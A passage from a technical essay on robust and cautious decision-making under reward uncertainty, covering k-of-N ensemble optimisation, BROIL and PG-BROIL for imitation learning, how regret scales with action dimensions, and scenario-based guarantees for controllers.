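In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) study this with an image task. The agent sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Naming the digit correctly earns 1, naming it wrongly earns 0, and the eleventh action always earns 0.25. After training, the agent sees clothing or letters, receives no more rewards and learns nothing further. The eleventh action can be read as asking for help, and it is the sensible response to a picture of a boot, although nothing in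 the training data labels it as safe.

The researchers train 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward of each action, each with different random starting weights and a different ordering of the examples. They treat each network as a draw from a belief over reward functions. The networks agree about familiar digits but tend to disagree about boots. An ordinary agent relies on one network and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. It will rarely ask for help, because it guesses a digit whenever any of the ten labels looks better than asking.

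### Improving the policy on the k worst rewards

Chen and Bowling introduced a risk measure called k-of-N in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (2012). It draws N reward functions from the belief and scores a policy by its mean return on the k worst. If k = N, this is the ordinary mean. As N grows with k/N fixed, the score approaches CVaR at level α = k/N.

To maximise it, Mohammedalamen and colleagues use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method that became known for solving poker games. Each round has four steps:

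1. Draw N networks and compute the current policy's return under each.
2. Average the k reward functions that give the lowest returns.
3. Compute each action's regret, which here means how much more it would have earned than the current policy under that average.
4. Add these regrets to running totals, and make the probability of each action proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero.

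The last step is called regret matching. Suppose the policy chooses "5" and asking for help with equal probability, and the worst of 20 networks predicts 0 for "5". Under that network the policy earns 0.125, so asking for help has a regret of 0.125 and "5" has a regret of −0.125. The next policy always asks for help. If all 20 networks drawn in the next round predict 1 for "5", then "5" gets a regret of 0.75, and the policy moves part of the way back toward "5".

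The agent's choice depends on how often each of these two kinds of round occurs. Suppose a fraction q of the networks predict 0 for "5", the rest predict 1, and all of them predict 0.25 for help. All 20 networks in a draw predict 1 for "5" with probability (1 − q)²⁰, so that is the 1-of-20 score of answering "5". Help scores higher once q exceeds about 6.7%. With 1-of-10 the threshold is about 13%, and with the ordinary mean it is 75%.

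Randomising can also make the policy less cautious than this suggests. If half the networks reward the label "5" and half reward "8", choosing between the two by coin toss earns an expected reward of 0.5 under every network, which is better than asking for help. The method guards against a bad reward function, but it averages over the policy's own coin tosses. Asking for help is better only when the networks are split evenly among more than four labels.

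### What the cautious agents did

When Mohammedalamen and colleagues solved the problem separately for each image, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, compared with roughly 2% and 1% for an ordinary agent. The paper's text reports a rate below 2% for familiar digits, but its detailed results show 2.8% for the 1-of-20 policy in this setting. That policy still labelled 96.9% of the digits correctly.

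The rates were much lower when one policy had to cover all the images. The 1-of-20 policy's help rate was then 29% on clothing images, and help rates on letters were between 3% and 6%. The k worst networks are now those with the lowest average reward over the whole collection, and a network that predicts a low reward for one boot may predict a high one for the next. Solving each image separately lets nature choose a new reward function for each image, which is the rectangularity assumption again. This seems more suitable for a system that must get every image right, but it requires a separate optimisation for each one.

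The cautious policies asked for help less often when the reward for asking was 0.1 than when it was 0.5. At 0.5, they asked on almost every unfamiliar image, and the 1-of-20 policy also asked on 7.6% of familiar digits. The method doesn't need anyone to label the safe action, but someone still has to set the reward for that action.

A second task had no help action. Naming digit *a* correctly earned a reward of *a* + 1, and naming it wrongly brought a penalty of (*a* + 2)/9, so answering "9" could earn 10 or lose about 1.2, while answering "0" could earn 1 or lose about 0.2. If all ten digits are equally likely, every answer has the same mean reward, −0.1. On clothing images, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies systematically chose lower numbers than the others. In a third task, a signal indicated whether help was available. The cautious policies used help when it was available and switched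 to lower numbers when it wasn't. A rule such as "ask for help with any unfamiliar image" would have failed in this task, because asking when help was unavailable brought the largest penalty.

The method failed when the networks had too little data. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained on 1% of the digits, or 600 images, lowering k no longer made the agent more likely to ask for help on unfamiliar images. They explain that the networks had seen too little data to infer that help gives a small but consistent reward. With 10% of the data, the link between a low k/N and asking for help was even stronger than with the full set. An agent can be cautious in this way only if it has learned that at least one option is reliable.

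The last task was driving on a small grid. The car earned 1 for each space it moved forward, lost 2 for each space off the road, and lost twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. In the test they could also appear on it, and at top speed the car outran its range of vision. Policies that used the average of all 20 networks nearly always drove at full speed. More cautious policies drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often. Some networks had generalised from collisions beside the road to collisions on it, and the worst-k rule gave those networks more weight.

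Training the 2,000 networks for this task took about 833 hours of processor time, whereas the 100 rounds of optimisation took about three minutes.

### Why this is not minimax regret

CFR uses regret only to optimise the policy. The regret compares actions with the current policy during imaginary rounds before deployment, and driving its average towards zero brings the policy close to the best k-of-N score. That score is based on returns and does not compare the final policy's return with J*(θ).

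Suppose the belief about θ in the pushing example is uniform over [−1, 3]. For a positive push, the lowest of 20 draws of θ is about −0.81 on average, so the best choice under the 1-of-20 rule is not to push, as under maximin. Under the 15-of-20 rule, the best push is 0.52, close to the 0.5 under CVaR at α = 0.75. Under minimax regret, it is 1.

One could change the second step to pick the k reward functions with the largest shortfall J*(θ) − J(π, θ). This would give a CVaR of Savage's regret, but the agent would first have to find the best policy for every reward function it draws.

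### From eleven actions to a continuum

With rewards between −U and U, the cumulative regret from regret matching over T rounds is at most 2U√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions. In a one-step problem, the average is therefore below ε after about

T = 4U²|A|/ε²

rounds, before an allowance for the random draws of reward functions. With U = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 4,400 rounds for 11 actions and 400 million for a grid of a million. In longer tasks, the bound on the number of rounds grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for the discount factor of 0.99 in the driving task.

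In practice, convergence can be much faster than the bound guarantees. Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran only 100 rounds, and the policies' values levelled off quickly. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because after 100 rounds with 11 actions and U = 1, its bound on average regret is still 0.66, more than twice the reward for help. The theorem also applies to the best policy found during the run, or with a weaker guarantee to a randomly chosen one, whereas the image experiments used the last policy.

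Under the theory, any learning rule whose average regret goes to zero could replace regret matching. Exponential weights, a standard alternative, needs a number of rounds that grows with ln |A| instead of |A|. For a million actions, the bound falls to about 2,800 rounds, but the algorithm still has to update a million weights in each round.

Online gradient ascent, which Martin Zinkevich analysed in 2003, doesn't need a grid. The agent keeps a single action and moves it a small step up the slope of the average of the k worst rewards. If the step leaves the permitted set, the agent returns to the nearest permitted action. If the action set has diameter D and no slope is steeper than G, the average regret after T rounds is at most DG/√T. In the pushing example, with pushes limited to [−1, 3], both D and G are 4, so 25,600 rounds are enough for ε = 0.1. For the same ε, the bound for regret matching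 on a grid of 1,000 pushes is 22.5 million rounds.

The method assumes that the action set is convex and bounded, that the slopes are bounded, and that the reward is concave in the action. The mean of the k lowest of N concave functions is also concave, so the k-of-N score has no false peaks. If the reward is not concave, as in the handle problem with narrow peaks, the score may have false peaks.

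Concavity is a strong assumption for a learned reward, because an ordinary neural network is not concave in its inputs even when the true reward is. Engineers could use a network whose structure forces concavity, but it would fit some tasks badly. In sequential tasks, the expected return Q(s, a) would have to be concave in a at every state, for every policy the algorithm produces during its run. The guarantee also assumes known transition probabilities and a finite number of states, and the implementation calculates each return exactly. Replacing regret matching therefore removes only one of the obstacles to using the method on a robot.

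### Learning a reward from demonstrations

A person can show a robot what to do more easily than write down a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from such demonstrations, and its Bayesian version produces a belief over reward functions. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use that belief in a method called BROIL. It maximises

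m · E[ψ(π, θ)] + (1 − m) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, θ)],

where m sets the weight on the mean, and ψ is a measure of performance. The simplest choice for ψ is the return J(π, θ). The other choice in the paper compares the policy with the demonstrator's policy π_E.

Baseline regret is the shortfall from such a reference policy:

J(π_E, θ) − J(π, θ).

Brown and colleagues reverse the subtraction and maximise the result, which is equivalent. Unlike ordinary regret, baseline regret can be negative, because the agent may outperform the demonstrator. Ordinary regret equals baseline regret plus the demonstrator's regret, so the two are close only if the demonstrator is nearly optimal under θ.

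BROIL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of red and white floor tiles the robot crosses. The agent can therefore compute the demonstrator's return under any set of weights from the average discounted feature counts in the demonstrations, without knowing the demonstrator's full policy. This takes one multiplication, which is far less computation than finding J*(θ).

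The choice of reference can change the robot's route. Suppose a demonstrator crosses six white tiles, and the robot can either do the same or take a shortcut over two white tiles and one red tile. Under hypothesis 1, the penalty is 3 for each white tile and 4 for each red tile. Under hypothesis 2, the penalty is 0.5 for each white tile and 8 for each red tile.

| Route | Return, hypothesis 1 | Return, hypothesis 2 | Largest regret | Largest baseline regret |
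|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as demonstrator | −18 | −3 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortcut | −10 | −9 | 6 | 6 |

If the robot must settle on one route, it takes the shortcut under both maximin and minimax regret. If it instead minimises the largest baseline regret, it copies the demonstrator. Under hypothesis 1, copying loses 8 compared with the shortcut, but the demonstrator loses the same amount, so the baseline regret is zero.

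BROIL computes its policy by linear programming. The variables are the expected discounted numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. Returns are linear in these variables, and the formula for CVaR adds only linear constraints. Solving the program takes polynomial time, but the method requires known dynamics and finitely many states and actions.

The same approach also gives exact minimax regret for a finite list of reward hypotheses. One computes J*(θ) for each hypothesis, then solves a linear program that minimises the largest shortfall from J*(θ). The hardness results of Engelen and colleagues don't apply, because they depend on uncertain transitions and here only the reward is uncertain.

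Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two small problems, with 2,000 sampled reward functions in each. In the first, a factory decides when to replace ageing machine parts. Doing nothing was cheaper on average, but could be very expensive for old machines. The policy never replaced a part when all the weight was on the mean. When all the weight was on the worst 1% of reward functions, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in machines of the two intermediate ages.

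In the second problem, a robot was given one demonstration, which stayed on white tiles and gave no guidance for part of the grid. With all the weight on the worst 5%, the version based on baseline regret avoided all red tiles. The version based on returns took a shortcut over one red tile, because white tiles might have low rewards too. Both versions had better distributions of returns than a maximin method and a risk-neutral one. However, the researchers measured those returns under the same belief that BROIL had optimised for, with no true reward function to check against. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL uses its belief well, but it doesn't test whether that belief was right.

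### Continuous actions by policy gradient

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace the linear program with a policy gradient. Their method, PG-BROIL, handles continuous states and actions and doesn't need to know the dynamics. For reward hypotheses θ₁, …, θ_N with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, and with returns as the measure of performance, the gradient is

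Σ p_i · ∇J(π, θ_i) · (m + (1 − m) · z_i/α),

where z_i is 1 if the policy's return under θ_i is at or below the cut-off for the worst fraction α, and 0 otherwise.

The agent runs a batch of episodes, scores every episode under every reward hypothesis, finds the cut-off and updates the policy. This uses data better than the CVaR policy gradient for random returns, which discards most episodes. Here the tail consists of reward hypotheses, so every episode contributes to the estimate for each of them. The scoring takes more computation but no more time on the robot.

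Baseline regret fits into the same formula. The demonstrator's return doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so subtracting it leaves each ∇J(π, θ_i) unchanged. The subtraction affects training only by changing which hypotheses count as the worst.

In a navigation test, Javed and colleagues used continuous forces to steer a simulated robot towards a goal on the other side of a grey area. Each step in the area earned a bonus of 5 on average, but there was a 5% probability that the true reward function gave a penalty of 500 per step. The robot drove straight through when m was high and took a longer route that mostly avoided the area when m was low. Setting m = 0, which put all the weight on the tail, made training unstable, and the resulting policy had a worse mean and CVaR than the one for m = 0.2. Replacing CVaR with the entropic criterion gave similar results.

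In two further tests with continuous actions, the agent learned the reward from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot had to pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target without entering a region that no demonstration had entered. The table gives averages per episode.

| Method | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey border | Reacher: steps in unknown region | Reacher: steps at target |
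|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean reward under the belief | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Surprisingly, the cautious robot in TrashBot also collected the most rubbish. Good behaviour in the demonstrations happened mostly on white ground, so the mean reward was about as high for being on white ground as for collecting rubbish. A robot that maximised the mean reward had little reason to collect anything. But many reward hypotheses penalised white ground, and under those the robot could earn a good return only by picking up rubbish.

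In Reacher, the belief contained rewards from −1 to +1 for the unknown region, with a positive mean. Agents that used the mean or best-fitting reward therefore often entered the region, while PG-BROIL mostly stayed out. The difference in time at the target between PG-BROIL and the mean-reward agent is too small to matter, given only three training runs and standard deviations above 60.

These results are promising but come from small tests with hand-picked features. One of the researchers supplied the TrashBot demonstrations, and the table reports the best value of m they tried, 0.8. An engineer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose m that way.

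Later work has not combined an ensemble belief, k-of-N optimisation and continuous actions. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, extend the k-of-N approach to agents that see their rewards only some of the time. Their test environment has six discrete actions, and they leave continuous actions to future research.

### When do ensembles agree wrongly?

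An ensemble makes an agent cautious only where its members disagree. The 1-of-20 policy never asked for help when it saw the letter O, because the networks read it as a zero. It also usually mistook S for a 5 and Z for a 2. These mistakes are understandable, but the policy was as confident in them as it was when it saw real digits.

Lowering k/N helps only if some networks predict the danger. If 5% of them treat an obstacle on the road as harmful, a draw of 20 networks has a 64% chance of including at least one of those. If 1% do, the chance is 18%. If none do, no choice of k and N will slow the car down.

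Networks in an ensemble are likely to agree on a wrong reward when they share a bias. Mohammedalamen and colleagues gave every network the same architecture and the same examples, and varied only the initial weights and the order of the data. Disagreement among such networks can reveal some of the places where the data don't determine the reward, but not a mistake that this kind of network always makes or a mislabelled example that every network has learned.

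Mohammedalamen and Bowling describe a related problem they call overgeneralisation. In their example, a household robot waters plants but is not always told whether it did well. With a network that predicts the missing rewards, the robot can apply what it has learned to unobserved plants and behave nearly optimally. But the same generalisation can also produce wrong rewards and undesirable actions. They propose k-of-N optimisation as a remedy, which can work only if the networks generalise in different ways.

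Continuous actions give learned reward functions many opportunities to make the same mistake. Suppose a robot arm's records contain torques from 0 to 0.6, and the reward rises steadily over that range. Above 0.8 the gears slip, but no record shows this. Networks made of piecewise-linear units tend to continue a trend beyond the data, so all 2,000 networks might predict an even higher reward at a torque of 1. Their predictions may differ in how much higher, but an agent that judged each action by the lowest of 20 predictions would still choose full power. With a short list of actions, engineers could at least check that each one appears in the data.

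The reward hypotheses in BROIL and PG-BROIL can all leave out the same feature. TrashBot's hypotheses combine only three features, which are grey ground, white ground and rubbish. If the owner also cares about not bumping into the cat, every hypothesis gives that zero value, so neither the mean nor CVaR over the belief penalises a collision.

Engineers can make the networks less likely to agree on inputs far from the training data by mixing architectures, or by adding to each network its own random function that stays fixed during training. They can also test for false agreement by holding back some of the data. For example, they could train an ensemble without any 8s or 9s and count how often the agent asks for help when it sees one. For a robot arm, they could hold back the highest recorded torques and check whether the networks disagree about them. Failing such a test would be a clear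 warning, but passing is weaker evidence because the held-back cases come from the same records as the training data, and the dangerous cases may be unlike anything in those records.

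## How does the difficulty grow with the number of action dimensions?

The robot arm with the box has one motor, so engineers can check its torques one by one. A common benchmark is a simulated humanoid with 17 joints, whose controller must choose a torque for each joint at every step. If we rescale each torque to lie between 0 and 1, the action set of a machine with d motors is the cube [0, 1]^d.

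### The cost of a grid

The simplest way to handle a continuum is to replace it with a grid. Suppose the reward is L-Lipschitz in the largest coordinate difference, which means that

|r(a, θ) − r(a′, θ)| ≤ L · max_i |a_i − a_i′|

for every θ. Divide each axis into n equal intervals and allow only their midpoints. Every action then has a grid action within 1/(2n) of it on each axis, and switching to that grid action costs at most L/(2n) in any environment. Rounding a minimax-regret choice in this way therefore adds at most L/(2n) to its largest regret.

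With L = 1, an error of 0.05 requires 10 points per axis, or 10^d actions in total. For the humanoid that is 10^17. A computer that evaluates a billion actions per second would take about three years to scan the grid for one state and one value of θ.

Long tasks need finer grids, because rounding the action can reduce the return at every step. If the expected return Q(s, a) of every policy is L-Lipschitz in the action, a grid with n points per axis loses at most L/(2n(1 − γ)) in total. With L = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a total loss of at most 0.05 takes 1,000 points per axis, or 10^51 actions for the humanoid's 17 action dimensions.

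Martin and Sandholm give this exponential growth as a reason to use gradient steps instead of grids in games with continuous actions.

### A peak that no rule can find

The robot that reached for a handle in one of two places could get its regret down to 1/2 by tossing a coin. Suppose the handle can instead be anywhere in the cube, and the reward is a pyramid-shaped peak of half-width w around it:

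r(a, θ) = max(0, 1 − max_i |a_i − θ_i|/w), with θ anywhere in [0, 1]^d.

If the agent acts only once, every rule, randomised or not, has a largest regret of at least

1 − (2w)^d/(d + 1).

For the proof, suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube. The expected reward of a fixed action is then at most the volume under the pyramid. At height h the pyramid's cross-section is a cube with sides of 2w(1 − h), so the volume is the integral of (2w(1 − h))^d from h = 0 to h = 1, which equals (2w)^d/(d + 1). The best reward is 1 for every θ, so the average regret of any action, or any random mix of actions, is at least 1 − (2w)^d/(d + 1). The largest regret is at least the average, so the same bound holds for it.

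For w = 0.1, the bound is 0.9 in one dimension, about 0.987 in two, and above 0.99999 in six. The one-dimensional bound is nearly exact, because choosing at random among the eleven positions 0, 0.1, …, 1 gives a regret of 10/11, or about 0.909, wherever the handle is.

The difficulty in this problem is that the agent doesn't know θ, and a rule that acts only once can't gather any information about it. A faster computer would not help as it would with the slow grid search, because an agent that knew θ could go straight to the peak.

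The bound depends on the peak being narrow. If w = 1, choosing the center of the cube has a regret of at most 1/2 in any number of dimensions. The bound also assumes that θ can vary independently along each axis. If a single unknown number sets all the coordinates, the peak must lie on the cube's diagonal, and choosing among eleven points on the diagonal again gives a regret of 10/11, whether d is 1 or 17. A robot with 17 joints and one unknown load may therefore face a much easier problem than one would expect from the number of joints.

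The pushing example also scales well because engineers can work out each motor's push separately. With 17 motors, each with its own θ between −1 and 3, the minimax-regret push is still 1 for every motor, and the largest regret is 34, or 2 per motor.

### Learning by repeated trials

An agent that can act repeatedly in the same environment can gather the missing information. Suppose it acts T times and sees a noisy reward after each action. According to *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013), Agrawal first formulated the one-dimensional version of this problem, the continuum-armed bandit, in 1995. The usual measure of performance is cumulative regret.

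For rewards between 0 and 1 that are L-Lipschitz in the sense above, Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011), in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*, prove that every strategy has a worst-case cumulative regret of at least

0.15 · L^(d/(d+2)) · T^((d+1)/(d+2)),

provided that L is at least 1 and T is at least L^d. They also describe a grid strategy that matches this rate up to a constant. It divides each axis into m intervals and treats the m^d cells as separate options. The width of the cells costs up to LT/m over the whole run, and learning which cell is best costs about √(T·m^d). A finer grid lowers the cell-width cost and raises the learning cost. They balance when m is about L^(2/(d+2)) · T^(1/(d+2)), which gives the exponent in the bound.

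The lower bound comes from hiding a small bump of height ε in an otherwise flat reward. The bump is about ε/L wide, so there are roughly (L/ε)^d places to hide it. Because of noise, the agent needs about 1/ε² tries to check each place, or about L^d/ε^(d+2) tries in total. *Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) proves a similar bound using a cone-shaped spike at one point of a grid, and averages over the hiding places as the pyramid proof does.

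Halving the average regret per round therefore takes 2^(d+2) times as many rounds, which is 8 times as many with one joint and 524,288 times as many with 17. The actual number of rounds is much less certain than this ratio. For an average regret of 0.05 with L = 1, it could be anywhere between the lower bound and the guarantee for the grid strategy, which are 27 and about 450,000 rounds with one joint, and 1.2 billion and about 10^36 with 17.

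Choosing m for the grid strategy requires knowing L. For smoother rewards, Bubeck and colleagues remove this requirement by first sampling actions evenly across the cube, then estimating L from the largest difference between the average rewards of neighbouring cells. Ignoring noise, the estimate lies between L − 7M/m and L, where M bounds the curvature of the reward. This is accurate enough for learning, but using the estimate in the formula L/(2n) would underestimate the grid error.

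These rates describe the worst reward function in the class, and robots usually do better. In 2018, Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues trained the 17-joint humanoid to run in about ten million steps with an actor-critic method, and simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel have since cut the training time to minutes. Unlike a reward with a narrow peak, a reward for moving forward has a useful slope at most actions. But these results don't show that training found the best policy, whose return is needed to estimate regret.

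### Which assumptions remove the exponential growth?

The table shows how the rate changes under stronger assumptions. The last column ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the engineers assume | Cumulative regret | Factor by which rounds grow to halve the average regret, d = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz reward | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | 524,288 |
| Reward with Lipschitz slopes | T^((d+2)/(d+4)) | about 1,450 |
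| Reward that falls with distance from a two-dimensional set | T^(3/4) | 16 |
| Linear reward | d√T | 4 |
| Linear dynamics, quadratic cost, d_x state variables | d√(d_x·T) | 4 |

With a linear reward, θ₁a₁ + … + θ_d a_d plus noise, the agent has only d numbers to learn, and trying one action provides information about all the others. Under the Lipschitz assumption, by contrast, a trial gives little information about actions more than ε/L away. Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade proved in 2008 that the best rate for linear rewards is d√T, up to logarithmic factors, so the dimension multiplies the regret instead of entering the exponent of T.

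The same reasoning applies to an unknown linear system with quadratic costs, where the system's matrices contain d_x² + d_x·d unknown numbers. In 2020, Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster showed that a controller can reach the best possible rate by acting on its best guess of the system and adding random noise to its actions. The noise keeps it learning, which prevents the turn-off phenomenon. Their result assumes that engineers start with a controller that stabilises the system.

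Concavity also helps if the agent can observe slopes. For 17 motors with pushes between −1 and 3, the bound for online gradient ascent gives an average regret of at most 1.7 after 25,600 rounds. That is 0.1 per motor, the same as for a single motor after as many rounds.

Smoothness reduces the growth but does not eliminate it. If a reward has smoothness s, where s = 1 means Lipschitz and s = 2 means that its slopes are Lipschitz too, the exponent is (s + d)/(2s + d). A reward with s = 17 in 17 dimensions is about as hard to learn as a Lipschitz reward in one dimension. Few engineers could verify that much smoothness on a real machine, and a gear that slips or a foot that touches the ground would violate it.

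Kernel methods express smoothness with a function that specifies how similar the rewards of two actions should be. For the widely used squared-exponential kernel, Niranjan Srinivas and colleagues proved in 2010 that cumulative regret grows at most roughly as √(T (ln T)^(d+1)). This bound still grows exponentially with d, through the logarithmic factor. For 17 dimensions and a million rounds, (ln T)^18 is about 3 × 10^20, so the bound is uninformative at that horizon unless the constant in front is tiny.

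Kernels help more when they assume fewer interactions between action dimensions. For example, if the reward is a sum of separate terms for each joint, testing 10 settings for each of 17 joints takes 170 evaluations instead of 10^17. If each joint also has its own unknown parameter, minimax regret splits into a separate problem for each joint. The reward for walking doesn't separate this way, because the best torque at the knee depends on what the hip is doing.

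### Counting the dimensions that matter

The covering dimension of the set of possible actions is often a better measure of difficulty than the number of motors. A set has covering dimension b if it takes about ε^(−b) balls of small radius ε to cover it. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) uses a refined version of this count to prove a lower bound on the regret exponent. If a mechanical linkage confines the 17 torques to a two-dimensional surface, worst-case regret grows as T^(3/4) instead of T^(18/19).

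A problem with few action dimensions can still be hard if the reward changes rapidly. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) covers the case of a single action between 0 and 1, where the rewards of two actions a and a′ can differ by as much as |a − a′|^(1/d). This is as hard as a Lipschitz reward in d dimensions, because the rapid changes allow just as many separate places where the best action could be.

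The same book shows when an agent can benefit from low dimension without knowing about it beforehand. Suppose the reward falls steadily with distance from a target set of best actions, and let b be the dimension of that set. The zooming algorithm, which adds new actions mainly where rewards look high, then has a rate of T^((b+1)/(b+2)), however many motors there are. If the target set is finite, the rate is about √T. The steady fall is essential because it lets the agent use even poor rewards to find better actions. In the narrow pyramid example, the reward is zero everywhere outside the pyramid, so rewards there don't help the algorithm find it.

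### Sampling the uncertainty set

Engineers also have to search for the worst environment, whose parameter θ may have as many dimensions as the action. The scenario approach draws N environments at random and minimises the largest regret over only those N.

*Regret Optimal Control for Uncertain Stochastic Systems* (Martin, Furieri and colleagues, 2023) uses sampling for linear systems with uncertain matrices, which the exact methods could not handle. Once a sample fixes θ, the clairvoyant controller has a formula. A semidefinite program then finds the linear controller with the smallest maximum regret over the N samples.

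Their guarantee is for environments outside the sample. Suppose the problem is convex and has v decision variables, including one for the regret bound itself. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(v + ln(1/β)),

then with probability at least 1 − β, a new environment has at most a probability ε of producing more regret than the computed maximum. The β allows for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative.

Take a single choice of 17 torques, with regret convex in the torques. With the regret bound, that makes 18 variables. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula requires 1,273 samples. A sharper formula in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) requires about 1,050. The exact condition behind both is

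Σ_{j=0}^{v−1} C(N, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^{N−j} ≤ β,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from N, and 901 samples satisfy it. Doubling the number of torques to 34 raises the simple formula's answer from 1,273 to only 1,953. The number of dimensions of θ doesn't appear at all.

A feedback controller has far more variables than a single action. Martin and colleagues tested a weight on a spring with a damper, where the stiffness and damping were each uncertain by 20%. With one input, two state variables and 20 steps, the controller has 381 variables, and the formula requires 15,793 samples at the same ε and β. Making the controller react in the same way at every step reduces this to 39 variables and 2,113 samples. In their tests, this simpler controller had a guaranteed regret at most 9% higher and took about a tenth of the time to compute. Its regret also exceeded the computed maximum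 less often in 10,000 new environments.

By the same count, a linear humanoid model with 17 inputs and 34 state variables would have about 110,000 variables and need 4.4 million samples. That growth is polynomial, but the semidefinite program would be much too large to solve.

Martin and colleagues also compared minimax regret with minimax cost, using 5,000 samples for each. The minimax-regret controller often had lower costs, sometimes even against the worst disturbance, because the minimax-cost controller is optimal only for a single worst combination of disturbance and environment. The comparison covers one small system, so it provides little evidence about machines with many joints.

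### A rare violation can still be large

The scenario theorem limits how often a new environment exceeds the computed maximum, but not by how much. Assif, Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case*, show how large the gap can be, even in a convex problem with one decision variable. The decision x lies between 0 and 1, each of the k coordinates of θ lies between −1 and 1, and the cost is xz − z², where z is the largest coordinate of θ in absolute value. The true minimax cost is 0, reached at x = 0 and θ = 0.

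With 20 coordinates and a million samples, the computed value was too low by about 0.25, or 12.5% of the range of possible costs. With 50 coordinates, the error was about 25%. Random points in a high-dimensional cube almost always have at least one coordinate near the edge, so the samples missed the costly region in the middle. Reducing the error to 0.01 with 20 coordinates would take around 10^20 samples.

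The scenario theorem still holds as the dimension grows. With a million samples and two variables, it guarantees that at most 0.003% of environments exceed the computed maximum. It avoids exponential growth only because it leaves out rare environments, which minimax regret is meant to cover.

The theorem also requires a probability distribution over θ, which minimax regret does not need. Martin and colleagues let this distribution represent either how likely each environment is or how much the engineers care about it. If the real environments follow a different distribution, the 5% no longer applies.

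### What remains for neural networks?

A neural policy doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because its regret is not convex in its weights. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) explains that a convex problem has no more support scenarios (samples whose removal would change the solution) than decision variables. In the pushing example, only the lowest and highest sampled values of θ affect the recommended push. A non-convex problem can have many more support scenarios than variables. Even if the theorem did apply, a network with 100,000 weights would need about four million samples.

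An alternative is to train the policy first, then count how many of the samples would have been enough to produce it. If that number is small, the policy probably generalises well. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) states a bound based on this count that does not need convexity. With 1,273 samples, β = 10⁻⁶ and a sufficient group of 18, a standard version of the bound limits the violation probability to 8.6%, compared with 5% for a convex problem. But finding the smallest sufficient group can be very hard. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that finding even one such group may mean removing samples one at a time and solving the problem again after each removal. For a neural network, that could mean over a thousand training runs.

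Pick-to-Learn, which Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, adapt to control, builds the group during training. Engineers fix an acceptable level of regret, then repeat three steps:

1. Test the current policy on all the sampled environments not yet used for training.
2. Add the environment with the worst violation to the training list.
3. Retrain on the list, and stop when every unused environment meets the requirement.

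The bound depends on the length of the final list, not on the number of weights, and it holds for any training algorithm. With 1,273 environments and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 4.1% if the final list has 18 environments and 12.8% if it has 100. *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (2026) uses the same loop to train a controller that must reach a target and avoid obstacles. The guarantee holds only if the sampled disturbances stay the same from one round to the next.

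According to Paccagnan and colleagues, older bounds based on the complexity of the whole policy class are often too loose to be useful for neural networks. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) offers bounds that depend on the margin by which the solution satisfies its constraints, and not explicitly on the number of variables.

When a simulator can easily produce new environments, an ordinary test may be enough. If a finished policy's regret stays below a preset limit in all 270 new random environments, its violation probability is at most 5% with the same confidence, however many weights it has or motors it controls. Paccagnan and colleagues object that a test set uses up data that could have improved the policy, which matters more for recorded flights than for simulated ones. For regret, the greater difficulty is the benchmark,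 because each of the 270 environments needs its own estimate of J*(θ), and underestimates would make the test too easy to pass.

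## What safety guarantees can these rules give?

If a policy's regret is at most R in every environment in the uncertainty set, then its return satisfies

J(π, θ) ≥ J*(θ) − R

in each of them. For the robot arm and the closed box, J*(θ) is 0 whatever the box weighs, so a torque of 0.685 never costs more than 0.77. An engineer can use that figure directly.

A regret bound is less useful where even the best policy does badly. Suppose a self-driving car gets a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for crashing, and on one icy road the best policy crashes 30% of the time. A car with a regret of at most 0.05 can crash up to 35% of the time on that road. To guarantee a minimum reward, engineers also need a lower bound on J*(θ). In the pushing example, where θ lies in [−1, 3], the minimax-regret push of 1 has a maximum regret of R = 2 and J*(θ) is never below 0, so the reward is at least −2. The actual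 worst reward is −1.5, while maximin guarantees at least 0.

With a suitable reward, a regret bound also limits the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe costs C, all other rewards in an episode add up to between 0 and B, and the safest possible policy has a catastrophe with probability p_min. A policy with a regret of at most R then has a catastrophe with probability at most

p_min + (R + B)/C.

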